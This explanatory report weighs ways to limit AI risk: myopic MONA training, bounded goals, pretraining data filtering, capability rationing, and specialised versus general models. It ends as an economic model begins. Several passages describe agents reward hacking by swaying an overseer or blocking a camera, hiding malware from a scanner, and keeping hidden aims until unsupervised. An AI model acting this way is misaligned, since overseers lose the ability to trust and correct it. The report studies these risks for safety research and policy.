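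AlphaGo's "Move 37" is the standard example of such a plan. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program made a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar's team concedes that MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. Suppose a strange move wins 60% of games but the overseer estimates 30%, while a conventional move wins 50% and the overseer estimates this correctly. The MONA agent learns the conventional move, but an ordinary agent can learn the strange one from the games it wins.

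However, a MONA agent can exceed its overseer's own skill. If the approval score accurately measures how well an expert would do after each possible action, the agent performs at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it picks the best next action at every step, which the expert may not do. With a perfect approval score, it would find the best possible plan.

Real overseers make mistakes, and these mistakes matter more as tasks get longer. Suppose a single bad choice ruins a job, and the right action gets the highest approval score 99% of the time. An agent that follows the score exactly completes 90% of ten-step jobs but only 37% of hundred-step jobs. An ordinary agent also gets a reward for the finished job, which can correct some of the overseer's mistakes.

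Developers could help the overseer with a prediction market, a research team or a simulation, but this can bring the exploits back. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the score of its decision as the approval. The agent learned to influence that copy through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. At the extreme, if the overseer waits to see how everything turns out before giving approval, the training becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

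An intermediate option is to let the agent plan over a few steps and rely on an overseer's approval for anything later. In Camera Dropbox, a longer planning horizon partly made up for a less accurate overseer, but it also made the agent more likely to block the camera.

### Replacing the perfect overseer

The overseer in the original grid experiment had near-perfect foresight, because the researchers calculated its scores from an agent that already behaved correctly. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced this overseer with two simple models that learned from examples. One predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted whether it would lead to cheating. Heath used the difference between the two predictions as the approval score.

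The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the poor result mainly to insufficient training. This agent had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails at everything has few chances to cheat, so we can't tell from this study whether a realistic overseer can make MONA both safe and useful. The study also did not repeat either of the language-model experiments. The tasks in those experiments had only two steps each, far fewer than in the jobs companies now give to agents.

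### The demand for long tasks

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. It has AI agents attempt many tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to the human time. The agent's "time horizon" is the human time at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this isn't how long an agent can work by itself, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The time horizon also isn't the planning horizon that myopic training would limit.

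Measured time horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the later model was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

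On 20 November 2026, METR published a new assessment with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

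The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

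Long benchmark tasks are also neater than most jobs. In November, the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Companies therefore still have a strong reason to train agents for longer, messier work.

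Whether myopic training would put developers at a disadvantage probably depends on the kind of work. A computer can check a finished program or proof, so ordinary reinforcement learning gets a fairly reliable reward for the whole job, and giving up that reward would be a serious loss. The choice of a research direction is much harder to reward by its result, which may take years to appear. A developer would need somebody to judge the intermediate steps anyway, and so would lose less by using MONA. But if AI models are still poor judges of such work, people would have to provide much of the approval, and their time is expensive.

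Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they considered the stakes low enough for developers to watch for reward hacking and correct it. Agents from several companies have since broken into real organisations' systems, which weakens that reason, though MONA might not have prevented the break-ins. Farquhar's team expects monitoring to become less reliable as systems improve, particularly if developers use the monitor's verdict as a training reward. For example, an agent that makes money by sending malicious software might learn to compress the code so that a scanner misses it.

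### Goals that an agent can finish

A related proposal is to limit the goal instead of the training horizon. The agent gets a job with a clear end and a restricted area to work in, and people have a way to stop it. For example, its goal might be "pay these 40 invoices by Friday" rather than "reduce the firm's costs", which is open-ended.

The earlier server example shows how this helps. An agent needs ten steps to take over the server, after which it works 25% faster. If it processes one invoice per step without the server, it would finish 40 invoices in 40 steps without the takeover and 42 with it, so the takeover only delays the job. With 100 invoices, the takeover would reduce the total from 100 steps to 90. But if the agent has 100 steps available and earns nothing for finishing early, it still has no reason to take the server.

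The end point alone may not be enough. If an agent maximises its probability of finishing on time, a spare server might raise that probability from 99.9% to 99.99%, so the agent again has an incentive to acquire one. The designer must also tell the agent when a result is good enough. In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization, in which a system chooses at random from the best few percent of a trusted set of plans, such as those people would make. If one human plan in a million is disastrous, a random choice from the best 1% has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being disastrous. Farquhar and colleagues object that it's hard to know which set of plans to trust and how large a share to allow.

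Restricting where an agent can act has worked best in settings that people understand well. An agent that manages a data centre, for example, can operate freely within safe limits. An agent with a general-purpose computer is harder to confine because there are usually many ways to reach the same result. Someone may block it from deleting a file but forget that it can overwrite the contents. Bounded goals also exclude some of the most valuable work, such as running a company department for a year, which requires an open-ended goal.

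### Whether long-term aims can develop anyway

An agent trained on short steps may still have long-term aims. Language models learn to predict one word or part of a word at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that myopically trained agents can also follow plans over many steps. They add that a developer who gives a model a lasting "character" may also give it aims that its later training did not reward. They cite Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that a model might learn to plan internally even if its training was myopic.

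MONA may create its own problem, because its approval score rewards actions that seem to help in the long run. Suppose an overseer approves whatever appears likely to save a firm money over the next year. The agent might learn to take actions the overseer would approve of, or it might learn to pursue the savings themselves. Both agents would behave identically wherever the overseer judged correctly. The agent pursuing savings would behave differently once it found a way to save money that the overseer would have rejected, and by then it might be working without supervision.

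The best reply is that myopic training gives an agent no extra reward for pursuing such a hidden aim, and the effort would often lower its immediate reward. This makes a hidden aim less likely to develop during training, but it might not remove an aim that the model already had. The camera-blocking habit disappeared because it lowered the agent's score at individual steps, whereas a model that waited until after training to act on its aim would lose no reward.

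A rule like Michael Cohen's ban on long-term planners could allow agents trained with MONA, but inspectors would have to check that approval does not depend on real outcomes. The rule would also have to limit the size of a step. Otherwise a company could treat a whole week's work as one step, set γ to 0 and call the resulting agent myopic.

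## Whether a general model can be built without selected capabilities

Myopic training limits how far ahead an agent's goals reach. Another approach keeps the model general but limits what it knows. A model that could write software, translate, and explain contracts, but knew very little about making weapons, would keep most of the commercial value of a general system. It would fall between Aguirre's narrow tools and the general models he wants to restrict.

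Developers normally train a model on almost everything and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The dangerous knowledge stays in the model, and if anyone can download the model, a few hundred steps of further training are usually enough to recover it. Data filtering removes the dangerous text before training, so the model never learns from it.

### How data filtering works

A developer who wants to leave out a subject goes through five steps:

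1. Collect examples of documents on the subject, and of harmless documents on neighbouring subjects.
2. Use the examples to build a classifier, and run it over all the training text.
3. Remove what the classifier flags, and train a model from scratch on the rest.
4. Test the model on the removed subject and on everything else, and compare it with a model trained on the unfiltered text.
5. Train the finished model on the removed subject, to see how quickly it catches up.

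*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a detailed public test of this method on biology that might help someone make a weapon. The researchers listed 6,178 technical terms and flagged every document containing at least two of them. Their strict filter removed all the flagged documents, 8.42% of the main training set. A milder filter also removed them for most of the training, but in the final stage a small language model reviewed the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which took about 1/300 of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

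| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing scores 25% on the multiple-choice questions, so filtering removed between 42% and 50% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of the remaining lead may be test-taking skill. On the original version of this benchmark, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. When they scored each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as chance. The general scores hardly changed, and most of the milder filter's apparent gain comes from a single reading test.

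The team then trained the models on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed subject, and the effect lasted for all 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much training and that someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think good text on the subject would be harder to get, since the fairly harmless papers and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to put together.

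Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. They report that accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would get about 25%, so this was a 33% reduction in the model's margin above chance. The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, so the result is weak evidence about a frontier model.

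### Finer filters

Filtering out whole documents also removes harmless text. On the *Deep Ignorance* team's labelled test documents, the keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. A document filter can also miss a few important sentences in a text about something else. For example, OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from snippets in English web pages.

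In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens rather than whole documents. If an article about indoor farming has one sentence on food poisoning, their classifier hides the medical words and the model trains on the rest. They used medicine as a stand-in because the models they could train were too small to test for real dangerous abilities. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the model did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with one thirtieth of the compute. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did only slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

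After the same refusal training, the model built with Rathi and Radford's best filtering method refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. Some researchers had worried about the opposite result, because a model without dangerous knowledge might not recognise a dangerous request and so could not learn to refuse it. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

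Every filter mislabels some text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method meant to limit the resulting harm. The method reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Flagged text can change only that part, and clearly safe text trains the network with that part switched off. After training, the developers delete the reserved part. Unflagged text on the unwanted subject also tends to change mainly the reserved part, so a missed document does less harm. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, this method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, but it slowed training by about 6%.

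In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed medical documents. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical articles to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million (about one book) after filtering alone. This is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is still only about twenty books.

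Glarou and Jaggi's figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the tests differ. O'Brien's team asked factual questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, and a model can improve at that partly by picking up the articles' style.

Companies have published much less than these researchers. Several leading developers say they filter their training data, but in 2025 O'Brien's team found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* noted that the documents companies publish with their models still often omit how much data was filtered out. It also cites a study that found one kind of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. O'Brien worries that companies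 treat filtering as a robust solution, and expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models become more capable.

### What filtering leaves in place

A user can supply the facts that filtering removed. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions about the removed subject and, for each one, gave the models a summary of a paper containing the answer. The filtered models did well. A model with a search engine can find such papers itself, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still lists this among the limits of what training can guarantee. The team points out that somebody who can search for a document can also read it without the model. Some readers may need the model to explain it, however. A further safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of the subject, helped protect against the supplied summaries, but no combination of safeguards the team tried withstood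 every attack.

Related sciences also overlap. In Glarou and Jaggi's models, removing medicine hurt performance in biology more than in other subjects, and a vaccine researcher may need much of the knowledge a weapons filter removes. A strong model might also work out some of the missing knowledge. In a test by Anthropic, its Mythos 5 model beat specialised protein models on one step in designing gene therapies without having been explicitly trained for the task. The company attributes this to the model's biological reasoning. The result suggests that removing specialist papers may achieve less in a model that can reason well from textbooks, although the test did not examine filtering.

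Filtering works best on facts that appear in a small share of documents. The ability to plan or to operate a computer draws on far more of the training, so there is no small set of documents to remove. Hacking takes much the same skill as repairing software, so a filter that removed the ability to hack would probably make the model a poor programmer.

For the same reason, filtering does little to prevent power-seeking, which requires planning but no knowledge of weapons. Rathi and Radford suggest removing text about how researchers test and monitor AI systems, which might make it harder for a model to evade tests and monitoring, but they have not tried this.

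### Rationing a capability

A developer can also keep a dangerous capability and control who uses it. In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, which would use it to secure important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. In June the company announced an expansion to around 200 organisations, according to 9to5Mac (2026).

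That month Anthropic also released a new model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, for the partners, has no blocks on cybersecurity work. Claude Fable 5, for the public, is the same model with classifiers that check each request. If the classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Fable 5.2 still uses this arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

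Rationing keeps benefits that filtering would destroy, since security teams can use the full model to repair their software. But it can burden everyone else. A classifier often can't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Anthropic set its classifiers to block many harmless requests, and at launch Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. The company also keeps all traffic for 30 days to look for misuse.

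The full capability still exists on the developer's computers, where a thief or a dishonest employee might gain access to it. A few organisations also gain a power that others lack, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to licences. Limiting access to the hacking capability did not make Fable 5 less of an agent either. Anthropic advertised it as able to work autonomously for longer than any of the company's earlier models.

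### Which approach a law could require and check

The US government has already used export controls to restrict access to models. On 12 June, three days after the release, it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past one of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same things, but it still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time and also blocked a larger number of harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. A workable access rule would have to depend on something a company can verify, such as whether it has vetted the customer's organisation.

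Inspectors can check compliance with such a rule by sending requests to the product and counting how many get through, and they can repeat the test after every update. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5. Outside bodies can also measure the capability behind the safeguards, as the UK's AI Security Institute did in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

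However, companies may hide some restrictions. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a covert limit on its use for AI research, then withdrew the limit after researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). A law could require companies to disclose every such limit.

A law could name the subjects to filter out of training data and require developers to record what their classifiers removed. Inspectors could then read samples of the discarded and remaining text, though companies would have to show them valuable training data. Checking that the model lacks the capability would be harder. A low score might mean only that the test was weak. Comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data would be the clearest check, but it would nearly double the cost of training and create the model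 the law was meant to prevent. A rule that required resistance to further training would also have to specify the test, since published measurements of that resistance range from 0.10 million tokens to more than 300 million.

Access rules are therefore easier to enforce for models that stay on a company's computers. They fail once a company publishes a model, because anyone with a copy can run it without the classifiers. Filtering the training data still offers some protection for published models, so a law could require companies to keep records of the filtering and test whether retraining restores the missing capability before they publish. The EU's ban on nudification apps already treats the removal of training data as one possible safeguard.

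Developers could also combine the two methods. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the public and a complete one for trusted users. O'Brien's team proposes a single filtered model and a separate library of sensitive documents that the company opens only to trusted users. This relies on the model's ability to work with facts it never learned. An inspector could check the library's access records without having to judge what the model knows.

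## Whether specialised systems match general ones at the same task

If specialised systems could do every job as well as general ones, governments could restrict general models without losing much, as Aguirre expects. The fairest test would give both kinds of system the same task at the same time, with the same data and similar computing power, but researchers have run few such tests. Many of the best-known successes of specialised AI are victories over people or older software, so they don't show how well a general model would have done.

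### Mathematics and programming

In 2024, specialised systems were ahead in mathematics. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and finished one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and people first had to translate the problems into Lean. A year later, general language models from Google and OpenAI read that year's problems and wrote their proofs in English, and solved five of the six. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records this as a jump from silver to gold in one year.

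The 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, allows a closer comparison. OpenAI prepared for it by training its general o1 model further on programming and designing a procedure for choosing which of the model's answers to submit. This specialised version, o1-ioi, competed in the contest. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports how o3, a newer general model, did when OpenAI later gave it the same six problems.

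| Contest | System | Kind | Score | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialised | 28 of 42 (silver) | Up to three days on some problems |
| Mathematics, 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | General | 35 of 42 (gold) | Within the contest's time limit |
| Programming, 2024 | o1-ioi | Specialised version of o1 | 213 of 600 | 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem |
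| Programming, 2024 problems tried later | o3 | General | 396 of 600 (gold standard) | 1,000 candidate programs for each problem |

On a problem with five parts, o1-ioi would have written 50,000 candidate programs and o3 only 1,000, though each of o3's attempts may have used more computing power. In training, o3 had learned part of the strategy that OpenAI's engineers designed by hand for o1-ioi, such as writing a simple but slow program to check the answers of a faster one.

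Neither comparison is perfect. The two mathematics contests had different problems, and Google gave its 2025 model a collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad questions. In the programming test, o3 had more recent training data than o1-ioi, and a version of o3 tuned for the contest might have done even better. But o1-ioi's tuning gave it no lasting advantage, since a general model overtook it within months.

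General models have since gone from solving contest problems to solving open ones. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, lists the main results of the past six months. In May, an OpenAI model resolved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry question. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most prestigious in mathematics, and in October it released 706 significant results together. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

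The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs the next day, and the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in it. It is much less useful as an explanation. It would fill about 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Mathematicians are also examining a rival draft of about 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If that draft is right, people would have had this particular theorem at about the same time without any general model.

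Still, the recent record strongly favours general models in mathematics. The subject suits them unusually well because a proof checker can reject every mistake, during and after training. Williams says the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting depends on physical measurements, and its best AI systems are specialised. Google DeepMind published its hurricane model in *Nature* in August 2026. It trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and on records of nearly 5,000 storms (*WeatherNext*, 2026). Forecasters used to need one kind of model for a storm's path, which depends on global air currents, and another for its strength, which depends on fine detail near its centre. The new model predicts both. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts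 were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Its three-day errors average about 100 kilometres in position and 11 knots in wind speed.

The model also needs little computing power to run. A 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips, so a set of 1,000 alternative forecasts takes under 17 chip-hours. When the European weather centre put its own AI system into operation, it reported that a forecast took about a thousandth of the energy that its physics-based model needed (ECMWF, 2025).

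The US National Hurricane Center's official forecast is a harder test, because the center's staff compare many models and apply their own judgement. The table draws on the center's review of 2025, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), and on figures for this year from *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026).

| Season | Storm's path | Storm's strength |
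|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2025 | DeepMind slightly better up to three days ahead | Official forecast better at 12 and 96 hours, otherwise about level |
| Eastern Pacific, 2025 | DeepMind better from two to five days ahead | Regional hurricane models better than DeepMind from 60 hours onwards |
| Atlantic and Pacific, 2026 to 6 September | DeepMind better, by up to 30% at five days | About level |

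In 2025 the official five-day forecasts for the Atlantic missed by an average of about 300 kilometres. A 30% improvement would cut that by about 90 kilometres, which could change which towns have to evacuate.

The official forecasters have been able to consult DeepMind's model since 2025, so their forecasts aren't independent of it. The forecasters also knowingly give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady, because sudden changes make evacuations hard to plan. Lowry notes that DeepMind's predictions for Hurricane Lowell in September were erratic at first, although they were the most accurate overall.

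A specialised system can be excellent at one task and poor at a closely related one. The European centre's AI system predicted the paths of storms well in 2025, but its forecasts of their strength were worse than a simple estimate from past storms. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, August 2026) presents a small additional model to fix this. Lowry reports that it reduced the error by a factor of three when the developers tried it on the 2025 storms.

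None of these comparisons includes a general language model. They show that people can have first-rate hurricane forecasts without one, which is what matters most for a steering policy. They don't test whether a general model trained on the same measurements would do worse.

### Driverless cars

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities, after adjusting for injury crashes not reported to the police. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% less frequent.

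The advantage varies by place and type of crash. It was 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles. Crashes with other vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end crashes fell by only 48%, perhaps because careful driving does little to prevent being hit from behind.

These are the company's own calculations, though anyone can check them against the crash reports it must file with the US government. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined about 50 million driverless miles and counted 64 crashes that would probably have led to a police report. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so past results may not apply to the current system. He also notes that remote staff help the cars when they get into trouble.

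The figures cover only ordinary streets, and Waymo has done less well on freeways. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to drive round highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred the company from freeways on 11 November, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city, for the second time in 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The company says there were no injuries or collisions.

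These failures fit Aguirre's warning about driverless cars in rare situations. A person who sees cones and parked patrol cars understands what other people are trying to do. A general model might understand this better than Waymo's system, but no general model has a comparable record of driving on public roads. The evidence therefore supports specialised systems for ordinary city driving but doesn't settle which kind of system handles rare situations better.

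### Proteins and genes

Predicting the shapes of proteins is the best-known success of narrow AI. In a 2020 contest to predict structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, AlphaFold's median score was about 92 out of 100. The organisers regard a score above roughly 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

*General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (November 2026) tested what leading general models can infer from a protein's sequence. The models had to find familiar segments, detect when a protein had lost a part it needs for its chemistry, and predict structure and activity. They did well above chance on every task, but their wrong answers were worded as confidently as their correct ones. The study didn't compare them with specialised tools, so it is unclear how close a general model comes to AlphaFold.

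In the most direct comparison, the general model did far better. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a general model with about a trillion parameters to Biology-Instruction, a specialised model. Both learned from the same underlying biological data, which the developers had reworded more fluently for the general model. The general model scored 78.14 to the specialised model's 2.57 on a test about how brightly proteins glow, and 72.70 to 19.79 on a test about what enzymes do. The developers credit both the general model's larger size and its reasoning, but the comparison cannot separate their effects. The score of 2.57 also suggests that the specialised model had barely learned the task, which makes it a poor stand-in for the best specialised tools.

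*The limits of bio-molecular modeling with large language models* (2026) ranked 13 language models on 26 tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1, a general model, came second overall, and NatureLM, a model built for science, was below average on most tasks. No model was best at everything. Because the test covered only language models, it too left out systems like AlphaFold.

Specialised models don't have to be large. Stanford HAI reports that a protein model with 111 million parameters beat the previous leaders on ProteinGym, a standard set of tests. A genomics model with 200 million parameters beat one with 40 billion. Both small models take as input the sequence being analysed and the matching sequences from related organisms. If a position in a gene has hardly changed over millions of years, a mutation there is probably harmful, and a model with the related sequences in its input doesn't have to memorise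 which positions these are. These results show that size matters less in biology than in language, but neither comparison included a general model.

Large general models have beaten some specialised language models in biology. There is much less evidence about how they compare with the best purpose-built tools. The main evidence is a test by Anthropic in which Mythos 5 beat specialised protein models at one step of gene therapy design.

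### Where each kind of system does best

General models outperform specialised systems on tasks that people can state in words or code, especially when a computer can check the answer. Specialised systems lead on tasks where the data are physical measurements, but mostly because no general model has been tried on them. So the expected pattern has been properly tested only for the first kind of task.

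There are good reasons to expect specialised systems to match general ones at some tasks. *AI for Biologists* (2026) points out that language has a shared grammar and a fairly stable vocabulary, which suits a single large model. Biological data range from molecules to whole organisms, their "grammar" is largely unknown, and new instruments keep producing new kinds of data. A general model may also have been trained on thousands of articles about hurricanes but none of the hourly pressure readings that a forecast depends on.

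The results for Intern-S1-Pro and Mythos 5 are counterexamples, since both concern protein data. They suggest that some of the specialised systems' lead comes from access to data. A company might close the gap by adding atmospheric records or protein measurements to a general model's training data.

Breadth can also help within a field. Stanford HAI describes GPhyT, a model trained on 1.8 terabytes of simulated physics. It performed up to 29 times better than models specialised in particular kinds of physics problem, and could handle problems that were not in its training data. DeepMind's hurricane model similarly benefited from training on global weather. A regulator could still treat both models as narrow, because neither can write an email or plan a business. A policy that favours specialised systems should therefore not limit each one to a single task.

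Specialised systems are also cheaper to run. Even if a general model learned to forecast hurricanes equally well, a weather service that needs 1,000 forecasts every few hours would probably prefer the specialised system, which takes a minute on a single chip. Specialised systems are likely to remain competitive at tasks that people repeat often and can score clearly, but less likely to in mathematics, programming and other work where each problem is new.

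### When general agents use specialised tools

The best approach to a job is often to combine general and specialised systems. Claude and Alpöge relied on Lean's checker, a narrow program that has no goals and only verifies proofs. Stanford HAI lists many scientific agents that also combine the two. One of them, SciToolAgent, operates hundreds of programs for biology, chemistry and materials science, and did 10 to 20 percentage points better than earlier agents on tasks that required several tools. In another, a general language model runs a robotic chemistry laboratory.

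An agent that can call DeepMind's hurricane model can give forecasts as good as that model's, so testing the agent would show little about its own ability to forecast. A more useful test of such systems would compare the general model with a person or ordinary software doing the same coordination.

Ordinary software can often run a specialised model without an agent. Suppose a laboratory wants to score 10,000 variants of a protein, and a specialised model takes one second for each. A scientist who spent ten minutes entering and reading each case would need about 1,700 hours, but a short script can submit them all and sort the results in under three hours. An agent helps only if the cases need judgement, for example because each result determines which experiment to try next.

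People were still much better at that kind of judgement in 2025. In PaperArena, a test in which agents use tools to answer questions from several research papers, the best agent got 38.8% right, compared with 83.5% for experts with doctorates. That agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now several generations old, so the gap has probably narrowed. But a tools-only policy would lose less in fields where scientists are still the better coordinators, or where experiments take so long that a faster coordinator would hardly matter.

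### Narrow models that come from general ones

Many specialised systems also depend on general models. *GenomeQA* (2026) describes three ways to build AI for reading DNA. Researchers can train a model on DNA alone, connect such a model to a general language model, or retrain a general language model to read DNA directly. A ban on general models would affect all but the first. The table applies the same reasoning to systems from several fields.

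| System | How it depends on a general model | What a ban on general models would do |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's hurricane model | Not at all; it learned from weather records | Nothing |
| ChatNT (answers questions about DNA) | Its developers connected a DNA model to a general language model | Leave the DNA model, but without the part that explains results in words |
| AlphaProof | Google used a version of Gemini to translate practice problems into Lean | Leave the finished system, but make it harder to prepare new problems |
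| o1-ioi | OpenAI made it by further training o1 | Prevent it from being built |

Driving may belong on this list too. In 2024 Waymo researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Gemini. If general models are the best way to teach cars about construction zones and patrol vehicles, a ban on them could hold back one of the most valuable narrow uses of AI.

The damage would depend on how lawmakers wrote the rule. If they banned only new general models above some size, developers could keep adapting the existing ones, which might be enough for many purposes. In the test of 13 language models, Phi-4, a general model with only 14 billion parameters, came first in two tasks about how molecules interact. But Intern-S1-Pro's developers think its size helped it learn more from the same biological data, so some narrow systems would probably perform worse than they would if adapted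 from a larger general model.

Relins and Birks would classify any product by the model inside it, so o1-ioi would count as general however narrow its task. Aguirre's accounting rules would ban even a small, harmless medical model if it had learned from the outputs of a model above the cap.

A government could instead let a few supervised developers train large general models and release only narrow systems made from them. That would preserve more of the benefits, but it would carry the same risks of theft and misuse as Anthropic's rationing of Mythos. Alternatively, the government could fund more systems that learn directly from measurements, but this works only in fields with enough measurements.

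## How much economic growth a tools-only path would give up

Even if specialised AI matched general AI at every task, a tools-only economy might still grow more slowly, because people would have to operate the tools. The most detailed estimate of this loss comes from RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), which compares two hypothetical economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI agents do whole jobs at least as well as people, and firms can add more agents by buying computing hardware. Sytsma presents these as the extremes of the range of outcomes, not as forecasts.

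### How the model works

Output in both worlds depends on capital K (such as buildings and machines), the level of technology A, and labour. Tool World has only human workers, H, and its yearly output is

Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

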